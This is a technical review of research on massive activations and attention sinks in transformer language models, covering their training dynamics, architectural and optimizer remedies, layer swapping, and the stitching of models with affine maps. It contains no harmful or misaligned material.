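Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median in every layer of nine Pythia models, using copies saved throughout training. There were no massive activations at the start. By the end, the highest ratio was 83 in the model with 14 million parameters, 2,350 in the one with 1.4 billion and 3,200 in the one with 12 billion.

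In the middle layers, the ratio rose quickly and then more and more slowly, and it was usually still rising when training ended after 143,000 steps. In the first few layers and the last one or two, it usually peaked within 60,000 steps and then declined. One formula describes both patterns:

f(t) = A · e^(−λx) · log x + K, with x = γt + t₀

Here t is the training step, A sets the height of the curve, λ sets how fast it declines, and K is the level it finally approaches. The parameters γ and t₀ stretch and shift the time axis. Across 188 layers, the formula explained an average of 98 percent of the variance.

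The researchers also tried to predict the five parameters from design choices such as width, depth and the number of attention heads. This worked fairly well for K, where the best method explained 85 percent of the variance, but failed for γ, where it explained 6 percent. All the data came from one model family, in which many of these choices change together with size, so it is uncertain whether a designer could control the spikes by changing a single choice.

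Longer training can make spikes larger or smaller. Chen, Tian and colleagues found that spikes in Ling-mini grew from 7,648 to 10,240 as training went from 5 to 20 trillion tokens. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the largest activation in their 7-billion-parameter model was 3,818 when trained on 100 billion tokens and 1,848 when trained on 200 billion, even though the share of heads with sinks rose from 46 to 63 percent.

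Two models with the same design can also have spikes of very different sizes if their training settings differ. Without weight decay, the largest activation in the model trained on 100 billion tokens was 12,275. Perplexity was slightly worse, at 10.4 instead of 10.1, and only 34 percent of heads had sinks.

### Do attention sinks cause spikes during training?

Each block normalizes its input, so it is not obvious why training should produce such long vectors. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the backward computation, which works out the gradients. If token t gives attention weight aₜₛ to token s, and gₜ is the gradient arriving at the attention head's output for token t, then the gradient for the value vector of token s is

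gradient at vₛ = Σₜ aₜₛ gₜ

Suppose 1,000 tokens each give 80 percent of their attention to the first token. The first token's value vector then receives 800 times the component that the gradients gₜ share. The other tokens split the remaining 20 percent, so each of their value vectors receives about 0.2 times that component on average. The difference is smaller for the parts of the gradients that vary randomly, because these partly cancel in the sum.

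Chen and Yao found that in Llama-style models with 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters, the gradients for keys and especially values were much larger at the first token than at other tokens. They call this concentration a gradient sink.

A massive activation counteracts this because RMSNorm shrinks the gradients passing back through it more when its input vector is longer. In the trained models, this shrinkage mostly offset the concentration, and the first token's gradient changed little across an attention block. On this account, training produces massive activations because they limit the gradients at the sink.

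To test the idea, Chen and Yao gave the model another way to reduce these gradients. Their modification, V-scale, shortens value vectors that are already short:

v̂ = v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

Each head learns its own constant C. A value vector with a squared length of 9C keeps 90 percent of its length, while one with a squared length of C/9 keeps 10 percent. For the shorter vector, the gradient also falls to 10 percent in directions perpendicular to v and to 28 percent along v. Sink tokens tend to have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. V-scale does not change the formula for the attention weights.

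The models trained with V-scale kept their sinks, and in some layers the sinks became slightly stronger. The first token's residual vector was clearly shorter, and the validation loss was slightly lower than without V-scale.

The result agrees with the prediction, but V-scale also changes the forward computation. Like gated attention, it makes it easier for a head to output almost nothing, which could reduce the spikes for a different reason.

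An experiment by Sun, Canziani and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this account. When they computed the loss only at positions beyond the first 2,048 tokens, 1.2 percent of heads had sinks, but the largest activation was 7,193, almost twice the usual size. If sinks were the only reason for spikes, the spikes should have shrunk. However, weaker concentrations of attention may have remained below the 30 percent threshold for counting a sink.

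### Changing the architecture

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested several ways of preventing spikes in models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Design | Perplexity | Heads with sinks | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Block outputs also normalized | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Block outputs normalized, inputs normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
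| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each coordinate of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate for each token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Gate for each head, the same for all tokens | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |

The changes to normalization removed most of the spike but left the sinks in place. Gates for each coordinate or head removed nearly all of both, provided the gates depended on the current token's vector. Neither approach noticeably harmed the model. A difference of 0.1 in perplexity at this level corresponds to about 0.01 in loss.

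These results are consistent with the damage caused by deleting the spikes from a trained Llama 2 model, because that model's later blocks have learned to use them.

Normalizing block outputs does not always keep activations small. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalize them, yet Gemma 3 27B had the highest peak in the survey of 24 models. The normalization's learned gains can enlarge a coordinate again, and many blocks can add to the same coordinate. This fits the finding by Chen, Tian and colleagues that activations build up gradually with depth in Gemma but jump in one step in Qwen2.5.

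The effect of gating also varies. Gating only roughly halved the largest activation in Qiu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter models. Su and colleagues found that gates on the full-attention layers of hybrid models made the spikes much smaller, but a small peak before full attention remained throughout training. Qwen3.5 has such gates, which may be one reason for its low peaks.

Replacing the gated feed-forward block is less effective. With the older two-matrix design, the largest activation was still 3,369, and 69 percent of heads had sinks. The largest activation fell to between 600 and 700 when a single matrix replaced the feed-forward block, or when the model had only attention blocks, because the values had to build up over several layers. Sinks remained in more than half of the heads, and perplexity rose to 12.5 and 10.8. The quadratic amplification in SwiGLU blocks therefore makes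 spikes larger and more sudden, but models can develop large values without it.

Smaller attention heads reduce both spikes and sinks but raise perplexity. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues cut the size of each head from 128 to 8 without adding heads, the largest activation fell to 291 and the share of heads with sinks fell to 4 percent, while perplexity rose to 11.3.

### Changing the optimizer

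If Adam's separate rescaling of each weight causes large coordinates, changing the optimizer should prevent them. Kaul, Ma and colleagues tried this in *From Attention to Activation* (2024) using OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients with random orthogonal matrices before Adam rescales them. They combined it with softmax-1, which adds one to the denominator of softmax so that a head's attention weights can sum to less than one.

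GPT-2 and Llama 2 models trained with both changes had the same perplexity as models trained without them, or slightly lower. The first token's share of attention fell from as much as 65 percent to between 1 and 3 percent. Softmax-1 alone was enough to cause this drop, but the largest activations shrank most with both changes. This is consistent with softmax affecting the sinks and the optimizer affecting how large values line up with coordinates.

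Some optimizers avoid the problem without an added rotation. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) analyses a product of two matrices that stays the same when the coordinates between them are rotated. With gradient descent or Muon, an optimizer that processes each weight matrix as a whole, such a rotation doesn't change how the product is trained, but with Adam it does. The residual stream similarly lies between the matrices that write to it and those that read from it.

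In practice, Muon alone is not enough to remove the outliers. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. Outliers remained with Muon but disappeared with Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, a recipe that combines Muon with two other changes, including a replacement for the separate gains in RMSNorm. Developers who use Muon often still train the token vectors and the gains with Adam, so some preference for individual coordinates can remain.

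Elhage and colleagues found that removing the separate gains made no difference under Adam. Both results can be right if outliers have more than one source and Adam's effect hides the others.

### A protected channel

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested another possible cause. The residual stream has to hold both intermediate work and the final answer, and perhaps the model creates large, stable coordinates to protect information from being overwritten. Vemula therefore gave models two streams. Blocks can write to and erase from a scratch stream D. A protected stream C only accumulates, and by the end of training the model makes its predictions from C alone:

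C ← C + c · P(D)

Here c is a learned gate between 0 and 1, and P is a learned map that starts as the identity. Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters, and the table shows results for the larger size. The second column compares the largest coordinate with the median one, using averages over all tokens. The third compares the largest coordinate's size at the first token with its average size.

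| Model | Largest coordinate relative to median | First token relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard, with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected stream, with a stronger penalty on writing to it | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The large coordinate came back in the protected stream. It was smaller than in the standard model but more concentrated on the first token, and the stronger penalty concentrated it further. Perplexity was similar in all four models (55.4 to 57.7). Vemula concludes that large coordinates have a function and that the model rebuilds them in whichever stream it uses for its predictions.

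A simpler explanation could be that the protected stream inherited its large coordinate from the scratch stream, since it starts out as a weighted sum of copies of that stream. Both had their largest value at coordinate 22, and nothing in training may have pushed the model to remove it. The standard model's largest coordinate was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it is an outlier dimension and not a massive activation.

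Vemula trained only one model of each kind and measured activations, not attention, so the results don't show whether attention sinks survived. They do show that a separate output stream is not enough to remove large coordinates. This is consistent with the larger experiments in which other changes made spikes much smaller.

### Would models without spikes be easier to stitch?

The removal experiments measured loss, activation sizes and, in most cases, sinks. They leave open whether the resulting models are easier to stitch together.

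One could test this by training two models of each design from different starting weights, fitting an affine map between the two at the same layer, and comparing the stitching penalties across designs. Normalizing block outputs would be a useful first case because it reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 while keeping the sinks and the RMSNorm before each block. A lower penalty would suggest that the spikes had been part of the problem. Gated attention removes both spikes and sinks, so a further drop could mean that the sinks also matter. The comparison should include the length of the first token's vector as well as its largest coordinate, in case a design only spreads the spike over more coordinates.

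## Why are first and last layers harder to swap than middle layers?

Deleting a middle layer from a trained language model, or swapping it with its neighbour, usually does little harm. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) found that models kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy after such changes, without further training. Changes to the first and last layers do more damage. Massive activations could be one reason, because the step-up and step-down blocks that create and remove them are close to the two ends of the network. But the first and last layers also do different work from the middle layers, which could make them hard to swap even in a model without massive activations.

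### Skipping and reordering layers

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) changed the number and order of layers in Llama 2 models and BERT-Large, without retraining the Llama layers. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, they altered a stretch of middle layers, left the outer layers alone, and tested the model on five benchmarks.

| Change to the middle layers | Effect on scores |
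|---|---|
| Skip them | Gradual fall as the stretch gets longer |
| Run them in reverse order | Less harm than skipping |
| Run them in random order (average of ten shuffles) | Less harm than reverse order |
| Run them all on the same input and average the results | Less harm than skipping, except on mathematics problems |
| Replace each with a copy of the centre layer | Rapid fall to the level of guessing |

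The middle layers still contribute when they run in the wrong order, so they seem to read and write a common format. But they perform different computations, since copies of one layer cannot replace the others.

The outer layers behave differently. Skipping an early layer of Llama 2 7B was catastrophic. Sun, Pickett and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between residual vectors at different depths, and the layers fell into groups. In the 7B model, the first two and last two layers were separate from a large middle group. In the 13B model, which has 40 layers, the groups were the first layer, layers 2 to 4, the middle, and the last one or two layers. In Pythia models of all sizes, only the last layer formed a separate group at the end.

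### The verdict depends on the test

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes two tests of whether layers are equivalent. Replacement copies one layer's weights over another's, so one layer runs twice and the other not at all. Interchange swaps the two layers' positions, so both still run.

In both tests, Garcia used the KL divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities changed. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the original probability to the new one, weighted by the original probabilities. A divergence of zero means no change, and 2.6 means the new probabilities are about 13 times lower by this average.

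In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, replacement worked well for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs, with a divergence below 0.10. The divergence was lowest for layers 5 and 6, at 0.036. The exception was the first two layers, at 2.60. The result for the last layer is unclear because Garcia also writes that every pair involving it exceeded 2.0, but the last two layers must be among the 22 pairs below 0.10 if the first two are the only exception.

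The results of the two tests differed more in Qwen3-8B. The average divergence under replacement was 1.13, even after Garcia excluded three neighbouring pairs that gave no finite result. Interchange was also better at identifying which layers could be removed with little harm. Removing the single layer it picked raised perplexity by 2.5 percent, and removing three raised it by 10.2 percent. Removing the layers picked by replacement raised perplexity several times as much. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests picked layers equally well.

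In every model Garcia tested, interchange caused no more divergence than replacement. This agrees with the finding that shuffled middle layers do much better than copies. There is therefore good evidence that middle layers tolerate reordering, but weaker evidence that one can substitute for another.

### Stitches at different depths

Swapping layers within one model tests whether its layers share a format. In *Generalization from Starvation*, Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) tested whether different models share a format. They joined models from the OPT and Pythia families, and Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B. For each join, they trained a linear map to minimize the combined model's next-token loss.

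Stitching the two models together at the same relative depth worked at many positions, though the stitched models had somewhat higher loss than the originals. One stitched Pythia model wrote fluently that functional magnetic resonance imaging produces images of the heart.

Baek and colleagues then varied the two depths separately and measured the loss for each combination. The token embeddings, taken before any layer has run, were extremely hard to stitch to any other part of a model. Vectors from the middle layers worked reasonably well, but the loss rose when they were fed into later layers of the second model. They could also be fed in near the start. For example, stitching the first 16 layers of Pythia-410M into the third layer of Pythia-1.4B worked, although both models have 24 layers.

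Results in such a grid depend both on how well the two models' formats match and on how much computation the joined model does, because the choice of depths affects both. Joining the two Pythia models gives a model that runs 38 layers, more than either model alone. A stitch from an early layer into a late one skips most of the middle layers of both models, and would probably fail even if their formats matched perfectly.

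Comparing layers at the same relative depth avoids most of this problem. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5 14B and measured the reconstruction error. The error was generally lowest between layers at the same relative depth.

When layers are joined at equal depth, the last ones are not always the hardest to swap. Gorbett and Jana's affine maps worked only at the last layers, where the source model has already computed its prediction and the map mainly has to translate it. The late-layer failures in Baek and colleagues' grid came from joining a late layer to an earlier one.

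### Where the spike begins and ends

Sun, Canziani and colleagues located the step-up and step-down blocks in seven models. They give attention blocks odd numbers and feed-forward blocks even ones, so block 4 is the feed-forward block of layer 2. For the step-up block of Llama 3 8B, the table uses the position at which Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues could prevent the spike (*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, 2025). The last column is calculated from the block numbers.

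| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down | Full spike present after layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 | 2 to 30 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 | 4 to 38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 2 | 64 | 1 to 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 | 5 to 26 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 | 5 to 44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 | 7 to 34 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 | 7 to 39 |

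These positions match the groups that Sun, Pickett and colleagues found in the Llama 2 models. In the 7B model, the step-up block is the second of the two beginning layers, and the step-down block is the first of the two ending layers. In the 13B model, the step-up block is layer 4, where the beginning groups end, and the step-down blocks are the last two layers.

The match could have two explanations, depending on how the researchers compared layers. If they joined all of a layer's vectors into one long vector, a single spike would dominate the similarity and create the groups by itself. If they compared layers token by token and averaged the results, one spike token among hundreds would hardly matter, and the groups would reflect a change in ordinary tokens at the same depth.

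Massive activations may also help explain why middle layers are easy to skip. Removing or reordering the blocks between step-up and step-down leaves the spike in place, and removing heads that attend mostly to the sink hurts performance little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that such heads are concentrated in the higher layers, and uses this to explain why earlier studies could prune those layers safely.

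### Four mismatched stitches

A stitch goes wrong if the source vectors carry a spike where the target normally receives none, or lack one where the target needs it. There are four such cases, all inferred from how the blocks work rather than from stitching experiments.

| Source model cut | Target model entered | Problem in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Before its step-up block | Between step-up and step-down | Missing spike |
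| After its step-down block | Between step-up and step-down | Missing spike |
| Between step-up and step-down | Before its step-up block | Spike arrives early and may be duplicated |
| Between step-up and step-down | After its step-down block | Spike stays uncancelled |

If the source model is cut before its step-up block, a token that should have a spike of 2,000 in the target arrives without one, and the next blocks process it as an ordinary token. Judging by Li's clamping experiment, Llama-3-8B would then lose most of its attention sinks.

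The target's step-down block would probably not add to the damage. Like the step-up block, it responds to the squared cosine between its input and a trigger direction. For a vector in a random direction at a width of 4,096, it would write only about −0.5 instead of −2,000.

A linear map is a poor substitute for the missing step-up block because it cannot square its input. If the first token has a cosine of 0.5 with the trigger direction and ordinary tokens have about 1/64, the step-up block can produce 2,000 at the first token and only about 2 elsewhere. A linear map that uses the same direction to produce 2,000 at the first token would produce about 62 at ordinary tokens. The map might do better by using other directions in which the first token is unusual.

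It may be impossible to produce the first token's spike from the token embeddings. Qwen3-4B adds no beginning-of-sequence token and encodes position only inside its attention blocks, so its first token has the same embedding as the same token later in the text. A map that treats every position alike therefore cannot give a spike to only the first one.

If the source is cut after its step-down block, the spike is also missing, but the first token may still be easy to recognize. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that its vector goes from more than 1,000 times as long as the others to less than 10 times as long near the end of the network. Much of this change comes from growth in the other vectors. A map could use the remaining difference to recreate the spike, but it would also have to turn late vectors back into middle ones.

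If the map carries the source's spike into the target before the target's step-up block, that block may not respond to a vector that already has a spike. The source's spike then takes the place of the target's own. If the block does respond, it adds a second spike, for a total of 4,000. Normalization removes most of the difference between 2,000 and 4,000, so the step-down block still writes about −2,000 and leaves 2,000 in the stream.

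**Target entered after its step-down block.** No later block cancels the spike, so it remains until the end.

In the last two cases, the map can prevent the problem by dropping the source's spike coordinates (setting the corresponding rows of P to zero). This loses little information about ordinary tokens. Removing a spike should therefore be much easier than creating one.

A spike with the wrong proportions can also cause trouble, even if a spike is normally present in both source and target. In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, halving only the larger spike turns the vector by 19 degrees. If the correct spike vector points exactly along the step-down block's trigger direction, the block writes about 89 percent of its usual output, which leaves roughly −1,030 in one coordinate and 170 in the other.

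Baek and colleagues' grid fits the prediction that spikes are easier to remove than to create. Stitches from the embeddings, which have no spike, failed, while the stitch from the middle of Pythia-410M into the third layer of Pythia-1.4B worked. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place the main jump in Pythia-410M at layer 5, so the source vectors in that stitch had a spike. But the third layer of Pythia-1.4B may not come before its step-up block, and this stitch also used more layers, which could explain its success.

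### What early layers contribute besides the spike

Lad and colleagues propose a different reason why early layers are special. They suggest that the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into larger units, a stage they call detokenization. A word such as "unbelievable" may be split into several tokens, and later layers need a vector that represents the whole word. A stitch that takes vectors from before this stage and inserts them after it would fail even without spikes.

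To separate the two accounts, we have to remove the spike and leave the other work of the early layers intact. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues came close by deleting the step-up feed-forward block's output only at the first token. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector then stayed within twice the length of the others, and the share of heads with sinks fell from 85–100 percent to zero. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the spike builds up in more than one stage, so they had to delete the contribution from every stage to get the full effect.

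This confirms what a missing spike does to attention in Llama 3 8B. Experiments on "super weights", single weights whose removal ruins a model, show the damage to the model's predictions more clearly. According to *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026), the super weight in Llama 2 7B connects hidden unit 7890 of an early feed-forward block to coordinate 2533 of the residual stream. That coordinate is one of the model's two spike coordinates.

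*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing such weights caused catastrophic damage in all five models where this was tried. Zeroing the weights of largest magnitude had no effect, so size alone does not make a weight critical. A single weight could write a large constant, but it's hard to see how one could be responsible for assembling words.

The reverse experiment supports the same conclusion. *House of Cards* (2024) identifies the weights that feed the largest hidden values in an early feed-forward block, where the spike originates. Setting these "massive weights" to zero destroyed the model's abilities, while keeping them and zeroing the others had a relatively minor effect. ("The others" must mean the other weights in the same part of the network, since no model could lose nearly all its weights and still work.) So the spike seems to be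 most of what the model needs from that part.

Garcia's excluded pairs provide less direct evidence. In Qwen3-8B, replacing a layer with its neighbour gave no finite divergence in one direction for layers 1 and 2, 6 and 7, and 7 and 8. Layer 7 contains the step-up block, so copying a neighbour over it removes that block, and copying it over a neighbour creates a second one. If three of the 35 neighbouring pairs had failed at random, both pairs with layer 7 would have been among them about 0.5 percent of the time. However, early layers may be more likely to fail for other reasons, and numerical overflow could also have caused the missing values.

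Spikes cannot explain why the first two layers are so hard to swap. In Qwen3-8B, the spike appears only in layer 7, yet replacement also failed between layers 1 and 2. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues saw the first token's vector jump in layer 3. Neighbouring pairs around that depth all had a divergence below 0.10, compared with 2.60 for the first two layers. Either a layer next to layer 3 can also write the spike, or GPT-2 Medium depends on the spike much less than Llama 2 does. The difficulty of swapping the first layer fits the detokenization account better.

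Fine-tuning can remove some of the model's learned dependence on the spike token. Shi and colleagues set part of the first token's input to zero in every attention block after the spike appears, starting with the coordinates with the largest gains. Zeroing 70 percent of the coordinates left Qwen3-4B's average score on five benchmarks almost unchanged. Zeroing all of them reduced the score from 64.4 to 37.9, but a model fine-tuned with all coordinates zeroed reached 62.2.

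The sudden loss between 70 and 100 percent makes sense if the spike coordinates have small gains, because the mask would then reach them last. Masking the coordinates with the largest activations instead of selecting them by gain caused substantial damage. For stitching, the recovery after fine-tuning suggests that training the receiving model a little could repair much of the harm from a missing spike.

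One could test the two accounts more directly by adding the spike by hand. In Llama 2 7B, this would mean skipping layer 2 and inserting average values at the two spike coordinates of the spike tokens, since average values are enough in the intact model. If the loss then fell to about the level seen when layer 3 is skipped, the missing spike would explain most of the extra damage from skipping layer 2. Any remaining gap would reflect layer 2's other effects. Inserting the spike in an early-to-middle stitch would likewise show how much of the stitch's failure comes from the missing spike.

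### What late layers prepare

Spikes are a weaker explanation for why the last layers are hard to swap. In Llama 3 8B, the step-down block is the last block. After it, the model processes each position separately, so an uncancelled spike can harm predictions only at the spike tokens. In a 1,000-token text with one spike token, even an extra loss of 20 at that token would raise the average loss by only 0.02.

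In Llama 2 7B, one layer follows the step-down block, and its attention heads can still read the first token. An uncancelled spike would make that token look as it did in the previous 29 layers, so the heads might treat it as a sink. This could do some harm, but less than losing a spike near the beginning, because that loss affects almost every later layer. In Qwen2.5 14B, the first step-down block is in layer 45 of 48, so the problem could affect a few more attention blocks.

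The rival explanation is that the last layers prepare vectors for one particular unembedding matrix. Lad and colleagues describe two late stages. In the first, which starts at about the middle of the network, the vectors become more closely aligned with the model's vocabulary. In the second, the last layer removes features that would add noise to the prediction. The outlier dimensions that favour frequent words, for example, appear mostly in the last layer.

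Csordás and colleagues found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. But the late layers mattered as much as the others for the prediction at the current token. When they applied the final normalization and unembedding matrix to the vectors at each depth, the predictions began to approach the model's final answer only around the middle.

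So a stitch from the middle layers to layers near the end skips much of the computation that forms a prediction. A stitch in the other direction gives the middle layers vectors that already favour particular next tokens. Both problems would remain even if neither model had spikes.

In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) found another reason why late vectors must match the receiving model closely. The unembedding matrix amplifies some directions of the final vector much more than others. Xu replaced the vector's components along the 5 percent of directions it amplifies least with their averages, and compared this with random changes of the same length.

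In all ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, the changes along the weakest directions moved the scores less than the random changes did, but they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average and raised the loss several times as much. This is possible because most scores belong to words that have almost no chance of coming next. After "She poured the milk into the", only the scores of a few words such as "cup" and "glass" matter, and the difference between these words can lie along directions in which the rest of the vocabulary hardly varies.

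This sensitivity remained when Xu removed the 16 coordinates with the largest average size or variance, so large coordinates are not its cause. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the additional loss.

A stitch near the end could therefore reproduce the target's vectors with a small average error and still mix up the most likely tokens. If the stitch is earlier in the network, later blocks might correct such an error, but nothing can correct it after the last block. An affine map can learn the weak directions of the target's matrix if its training rewards correct predictions, which may be why Gorbett and Jana could join models at the last layers. Xu changed only the final vector, so it is unclear how many layers before the end are equally sensitive.

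## How do large coordinates affect an affine map between two models?

If both models have a massive activation at the same tokens, an affine map can carry it from one coordinate to another. If only the receiving model has one, the map has to produce it from coordinates of ordinary size, which can add errors at every other token. Large coordinates also dominate the squared error that researchers minimize and report. Several stitching studies used methods that reduce these problems, but they rarely measured how much of a stitch's loss comes from large coordinates.

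### The weight of one entry in the squared error

Suppose a model of width 4,096 reads a 512-token text, and every entry of its residual stream has a typical size of 1, except for a spike of 2,000 at the first token. The squares of the ordinary entries add up to about 2.1 million. The square of the spike is 4 million, or about 66 percent of the total. In a 128-token text, its share would be 88 percent.

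Subtracting each coordinate's mean barely changes these shares. In the 512-token text, the spike accounts for 66 percent of the variance, so a map that reproduced everything except the spike would explain only 34 percent.

How much the spike distorts the map itself depends on the fitting method. Let hₜ be the source model's vector at token t and yₜₖ the target model's value at coordinate k. Least squares minimizes

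E = Σₖ Σₜ (hₜ·pₖ + cₖ − yₜₖ)²

where pₖ is column k of the matrix P. Each column appears in only one term of the outer sum, so each can be fitted separately. A spike in one target coordinate therefore has no effect on the map's other outputs, however large it is.

The outputs do affect one another if the map has a shared hidden layer or if the fit includes a penalty on the matrix as a whole. Choosing between maps by their total error also gives the spike most of the weight.

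The spike's own column is always imbalanced. The first token's squared value is about 7,800 times the sum of the squared values at the other 511 tokens.

### Moving a spike and creating one

Suppose the source has a spike of 2,000 in one coordinate and the target has a spike of 1,000 in another. A single weight of 0.5 between the two coordinates reproduces the target's spike. At ordinary tokens, where the source coordinate is about 1, the same weight adds only about 0.5 to the target coordinate. If the target has several spike coordinates, the map can produce all of their spikes from one source coordinate, because the ratios between the spikes are fixed.

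The spike also restricts the other weights on the source coordinate. A weight of 0.1 would add 200 to some target coordinate at the first token, so least squares keeps these weights close to zero. The map then can't use whatever information the source coordinate carries at ordinary tokens, but this is a small loss with 4,096 coordinates available.

If only the target has a spike, the map needs some signal that singles out the first token. Let this signal be 1 at the first token and vary around zero with typical size q at the other 511. If the map multiplies it by w, the squared error in the spike coordinate is roughly

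(2,000 − w)² + 511 · w² · q²

which is smallest at w = 2,000 / (1 + 511q²). The table shows the result for three values of q.

| Signal at ordinary tokens (q) | Spike produced at the first token | Typical error at ordinary tokens | Change in direction of ordinary vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 1,334 | 42 | 33° |
| 1/100 | 1,903 | 19 | 17° |
| 1/1,000 | 1,999 | 2 | 2° |

The first row uses the ratio from the earlier example of a missing step-up block. The map produces two thirds of the spike, but it also creates a false outlier dimension at all the other tokens. The receiving model's next RMSNorm then shrinks those tokens' remaining coordinates by about 16 percent. Since RMSNorm's output changes little when a spike is the wrong size, the map does the receiving model more harm than good, even though it minimizes the squared error.

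The severity of the problem depends on how distinctive the first token's vector is in the source model. The problem is easier for a nonlinear map, which can threshold the signal and produce a spike only where the signal is strong.

If only the source has a spike, least squares will drop it, provided the fitting data include the first token.

### Leaving special tokens out of the fit

Chen and colleagues excluded all special tokens, such as a beginning-of-sequence marker, when they fitted their maps. They fitted maps in both directions at once, using a loss that summed the errors of the two maps and the errors after a round trip through both.

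The fitting data were 180,000 samples of web text with a context of 512 tokens (128 for Gemma). The table shows the next-token losses on another 1,000 samples.

| Models | Narrower alone | Wider alone | Narrower into wider | Wider into narrower | Wider to narrower and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
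| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the stitched model. That fits the stitch from GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium, which performs almost exactly like GPT-2 small. In the other five stitches, the loss is higher than that of either model alone, so the stitching itself also hurts performance.

In the last column, the wider model's own vectors pass through the narrower space and back, so weaker lower layers can't contribute to the gap. The gap is then 0.15 for Pythia, 0.04 for GPT-2 and 0.30 for Gemma, compared with 0.85, 0.31 and 0.92 when the narrower model supplies the lower layers. The difference in width therefore seems to explain at most a third of the gap. The rest could come from the narrower model's weaker lower layers, a mismatch in format or large coordinates.

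Mapping in the other direction, from the narrower model to the wider one and back, worsens the result by at most 0.02. This doesn't show that the mapped first token is usable in the wider model, because two linear maps that undo each other on ordinary vectors also roughly undo each other on a spike, even if the wider model couldn't use the vector in between.

Masking special tokens keeps the spike from dominating the fit if the spike token is one of them. In a separate test on GPT-2, Chen and colleagues measured attention to a beginning-of-sequence token, so the texts in that test began with one. The mask removed the main spike token if the fitting texts also began with one, but the spike stayed in the fit if they began with an ordinary word.

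The drawback is that the fit doesn't constrain what the map does to the tokens left out. Suppose the source's spike coordinate is useful at ordinary tokens, and its row of P has length 1, spread evenly over 4,096 target coordinates, so that each weight is 1/64. At the first token, a spike of 2,000 would add about 31 to every target coordinate. The result would be about as long as a spike vector, but no coordinate would stand out, and after RMSNorm it would look like an ordinary token.

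Whether this happened depends on how the joined model handled the first token. Chen and colleagues do not specify this when they describe training and evaluation. They may have applied the map to every position or kept the receiving model's own vector at the first token. The losses suggest that the first token was not badly damaged, because clamping the large coordinates did far more harm to GPT-2 and Pythia models in Li's experiment, although Li clamped them at every token.

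Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that leaving tokens out of a stitch's training can make it work less well. They fitted a stitch between the instruction-tuned versions of the two Gemma models and used it to transfer steering vectors, which are directions added to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Vectors meant to make the model follow formatting instructions worked less well than vectors that changed the language of the response. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the stitch could not reconstruct the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, because it had never been trained on them.

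The optimizer may also limit these maps. Chen and colleagues used Adam with a learning rate that fell from 0.0001 over about 36,000 steps. Adam changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so an entry of the fixed vector c that starts at zero can reach only about 2. If an outlier dimension has an average of 60, the map has to produce most of that average through P, for example by copying it from a large coordinate in the source. Solving for the map directly, or subtracting the averages first, would avoid this limit.

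### Why normalization complicates transferred autoencoders

Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to transfer sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a residual vector as a sum of a few learned directions, which researchers can try to interpret. To use model A's autoencoder in model B, one maps B's vector to A, applies the autoencoder, and maps the result back.

An autoencoder starts and ends with an affine step, so the two maps can be merged into its weights. If Wₑ is its input matrix and P↓ is the matrix that maps B to A, the new input matrix is P↓Wₑ. The result is an ordinary autoencoder for model B that can be trained further.

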